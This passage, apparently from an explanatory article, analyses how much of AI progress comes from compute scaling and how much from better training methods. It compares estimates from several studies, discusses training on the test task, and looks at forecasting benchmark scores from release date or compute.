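2. They used this k to calculate b = C − k ln F for every other model, leaving out distilled ones. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year.

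The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

We can use the same numbers to divide the frontier's progress between scale and better methods. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, scale adds 0.168 × ln 4.5, or about 0.25 units a year. Better methods add about 0.30, and the total of 0.55 matches the observed rate.

This agreement doesn't confirm the result, because b is whatever capability remains after subtracting the estimated effect of compute. The two parts would add up to the total even if k were wrong. The residual b also includes gains that many people wouldn't call better training methods. If a reasoning model scores higher because it writes thousands of extra tokens during the test, F doesn't change and the whole gain goes into b. The same happens if testers use a better harness or if the compute estimate is too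 low.

Ho and colleagues needed model families because compute and release date are so closely correlated at the frontier. Suppose compute grows exactly 4.5-fold every year and capability rises by 0.55. Very different values of k then fit the data equally well:

| Assumed k | Yearly gain from scale | Yearly gain from methods | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 54-fold |
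| 0.168 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 6-fold |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.4-fold |

To separate the effect of larger scale from that of better methods, an analyst needs models of different sizes from the same date, or models of the same size from different dates. Adding more frontier models wouldn't help if they all followed the same trend in size over time.

### Why the estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year

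The estimate of k from the LLaMA families rests on only 12 models, and the families disagree.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

Across the three intervals, the yearly gain could range from nothing to 50-fold. When k is lower, compute explains less of the frontier's rise, and the formula gives a larger contribution from methods. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to leave it out.

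The estimate also depends on which models the analyst follows over time. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the highest b at each date, instead of those with the highest capability, the central estimate rose from 6-fold to 9-fold. A very capable model can have a low b if its developer made up for mediocre methods with a huge amount of compute.

Other analysts measure catch-up progress. They record the first model to reach a certain score, then track the least compute any later model has used to reach it. For models from 2023 to 2025, estimates made this way show the required compute falling about 16-fold to 60-fold a year, depending on how the analyst averages results across scores.

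Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can train on the first model's outputs and know that the goal is achievable. The first model may also have used more compute than it needed. If Grok 3 were the first to reach some score and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it a week later with a tenth of the compute, a catch-up chart would show a tenfold gain within that week, even though no new method was invented during it. Errors in the compute estimates can exaggerate the gain further, because picking the model with the least estimated compute tends to favor models whose compute is underestimated.

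The low end of the range, about 2.8-fold a year, comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho, Besiroglu and others, as cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). The Ho study covers only pre-training from 2012 to 2023, so it leaves out most of the recent gains from post-training and reasoning.

A government that wants to know how soon smaller developers will be able to copy a dangerous capability should use the catch-up rate. But multiplying that rate by the growth in compute is a bad way to forecast the best systems, because much of catch-up consists of repeating, with less compute, what somebody has already done.

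### Whether leading companies have a "secret sauce"

Better methods may be common knowledge or the property of one company. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the two with data on 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025. They left out reasoning models, because they had no data on the compute those models use when answering. They fitted this formula to scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam questions:

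ln(p/(1 − p)) = constant + β log₁₀ F + period + developer + remainder

Here p is the score after a correction for guessing. The period term is the same for all models released at about the same time, so it measures shared progress. The developer term measures a company's lasting advantage, and the remainder covers what is particular to one model. Dividing any of these terms by β and raising 10 to the result converts the term into a multiple of compute.

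Shared methods became 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. Differences between companies were larger. Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Even within one company, after allowing for release period, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

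At the frontier, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute. The best model in their first period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%, and the best in their last, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6%. They estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute. Their formula predicts a larger gain than this from the added compute alone, so they conclude that GPT-4.5 was inefficient for an OpenAI model.

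This conclusion depends heavily on an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues put it at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates 2.1 × 10²⁶, about a nineteenth as much. With Epoch AI's figure and the same β, compute would explain about 75% of the gain between the two models instead of more than 100%. Scale would still be the largest factor, but GPT-4.5 would no longer look so inefficient. When Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the models whose compute figures came from this less certain source, scale remained the main driver of progress at the frontier.

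The estimate of shared progress is less stable. Almost all of the 7.5-fold gain appears between the first period and the second, with none between the second and the third. The paper's appendix also gives results for the ten major developers alone, which we can convert in the same way:

| Models included | β | Shared gain, early 2023 to late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All 809 | 0.79 | 7.5-fold |
| 122 from major developers | 0.89 | 2.2-fold |
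| Smaller half of the 122 | 1.10 | 1.7-fold |
| Larger half of the 122 | 0.47 | 51-fold |

The two gains of about twofold could be due to chance. The 51-fold gain is statistically significant, but like the LLaMA 3.1 estimate, it depends on a low β, which makes progress in methods look fast. Errors in the compute estimates for the largest models could have lowered β. The estimates also depend on the benchmark. On the difficult mathematics problems of MATH Level 5, the shared gain for all developers was 11-fold instead of 7.5-fold.

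Methods mattered much more for small models. Google's Flan UL2 scored 16.6% on MMLU-Pro in early 2023, and Nvidia's Minitron 4B later scored 18.0% with a fiftieth of the compute. In the formula, shared progress and Nvidia's own advantage account for about equal parts of this saving. Nvidia's advantage includes its use of teacher models, whose training compute the formula leaves out, so the true saving may be smaller.

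### Gains that grow with scale

All of these estimates express the gain from better methods as a single multiple of compute. That works if a new method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, but some methods save a larger proportion in larger runs.

Suppose a model's avoidable errors are proportional to F^−0.08 with an old method and F^−0.10 with a new one, where F is training compute. The two methods do equally well at some small amount of compute. At 10,000 times that amount, the new method is 10 times as efficient as the old one, and at 100 million times, it is 100 times as efficient. If a developer adopts the new method and then increases compute 4.5-fold a year, the method's measured efficiency relative to the old one grows by 46% a year without any further invention.

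Gundlach and colleagues looked for such effects by training small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. Most of the smaller changes they tested, such as a different way of encoding word order, reduced the compute needed by less than half. The gains also overlapped, so multiplying them together predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but all the changes combined improved on it only 7.9-fold.

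The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of text prediction and 29 times less to reach a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the total on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
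| Chinchilla's division of compute between parameters and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes whose gain doesn't depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | 3,360-fold | 100% |

The two changes that depend on scale therefore account for 88% of the gain, measured on a log scale because the gains multiply. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be as low as 20-fold, so a university laboratory may have benefited far less from the same ideas than a large company did.

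These findings imply that the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the method chosen for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always twice that of ordinary Transformers, so the growth rate relative to those is zero. A fast rate relative to an old method therefore doesn't mean that developers are still finding better methods.

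The extrapolation is very long, so a small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the 352-fold figure a lot. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly 100,000 times less than the 2023 level. The two changes still made up most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in slopes by 25% either way. But they acknowledge that few people have studied how to train large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap.

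Evidence from more recent models is mixed. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in β over time, which suggests that developers' methods from 2022 to 2025 mostly gave similar savings at all scales. Ho and colleagues assume a constant k and say they had too little data to test that assumption. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments cover innovations only up to 2023, so they don't refute the estimate of 6-fold a year for later models, but they do make it risky to apply that figure to models much smaller than those at the frontier, or to a future in which compute stops growing.

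### Training on the test task

Developers can also raise a model's score by preparing it for the kind of question used in a benchmark, which is called training on the test task. This differs from contamination because the training data doesn't include the test questions or answers. A developer might add thousands of other multiple-choice questions to the training data, or choose the mix of text that gives the best benchmark results.

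*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) measures the effect of training on the test task. It compares 56 models that had only been pre-trained, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, split by whether they were trained before or after November 2023, about when developers began to describe this practice in their technical reports. At equal training compute, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

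They then gave every model the same extra training before testing it again. The training used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to about half a point on both tests, which was not statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the extra training, and some rose from chance level to a respectable score.

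Larger models still did better than smaller ones after the extra training, so a ceiling on the scores can't explain why the lead disappeared. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also recreated the lead by giving the extra training to one copy of each of the larger old models. Those copies outscored the unchanged old models by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had.

Another experiment changed only the format of the questions. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI, testers usually check which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead over older ones in this format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead listed the four answers and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models had a large lead. Since the questions were the same, the newer models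 were probably better at multiple choice and had not simply memorized the answers.

In the formula C = k ln F + b, all of this raises b. Whether it should count as algorithmic progress depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a model to solve school mathematics problems benefits when a developer trains it on them. But if an old model can match the gain after brief training on similar problems, the gain is poor evidence that the new model learns more from its compute in general. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that after the adjustment, newer models scored only slightly higher for their compute than the best older ones.

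They report similar results for five other benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, so training on the test task may explain part of the 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues found. But the experiments didn't include frontier reasoning models, and brief training on practice questions is unlikely to make GPT-4 as capable as GPT-5.

### Release date and compute as predictors

A forecaster may not need to know why scores rise, as long as the trend continues. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting the best benchmark scores. Each method started from either release date or training compute. They adjusted the compute figures for models trained on more text than is optimal for their size. Two methods predicted the benchmark score directly. The other four first predicted a general measure of capability and then used it to predict the score.

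One of these general measures was the first principal component of the models' scores on other benchmarks. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers.

Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They fitted each method to the earliest models, predicted the scores of the next group, then added that group to the data and repeated the process. The table shows the typical error (root mean square) for frontier models, in percentage points.

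| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date did better in both two-step comparisons and slightly worse in the direct one. Each test group had few frontier models, and some groups covered only two months, so the smaller differences may be noise.

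When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all the models instead of only the best ones, compute was a better predictor than release date, with an error of 10.2 points compared with 14.6. This makes sense because companies release small and large models in the same month, and the date can't distinguish them. At the frontier, release date reflects both larger training runs and better methods, while compute reflects only the larger runs.

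Pimpale and colleagues chose release date and Elo rating to forecast performance on agent benchmarks, although the first principal component had done slightly better. Developers no longer published the training compute of most frontier models, and some of those models lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate the principal component. Almost all of them had a release date and an Elo rating.

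Pimpale and colleagues predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would be 87% by January 2026. The record in February was 80.9%, so the forecast was about 6 points too high, which is within the method's usual error. They had thought the forecast might be too low, because their method ignored the new reasoning models. They couldn't have known that faulty tasks probably limited honest scores to about 84%.

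They also predicted a score of 54% for models in their own simple harness, which allowed 50 messages per task. This forecast can't be checked against public results, because the choice of harness affects scores too much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

We can use Ho and colleagues' estimates to calculate how far off a forecast based on release date would be if compute grew more slowly. If compute grew twofold a year instead of 4.5-fold, scale would contribute 0.12 units a year instead of 0.25. If methods kept adding 0.30, the frontier would gain about 0.41 units a year, a quarter less than before. The frontier would slow further if new methods save more compute in larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest, because methods would then contribute less too.
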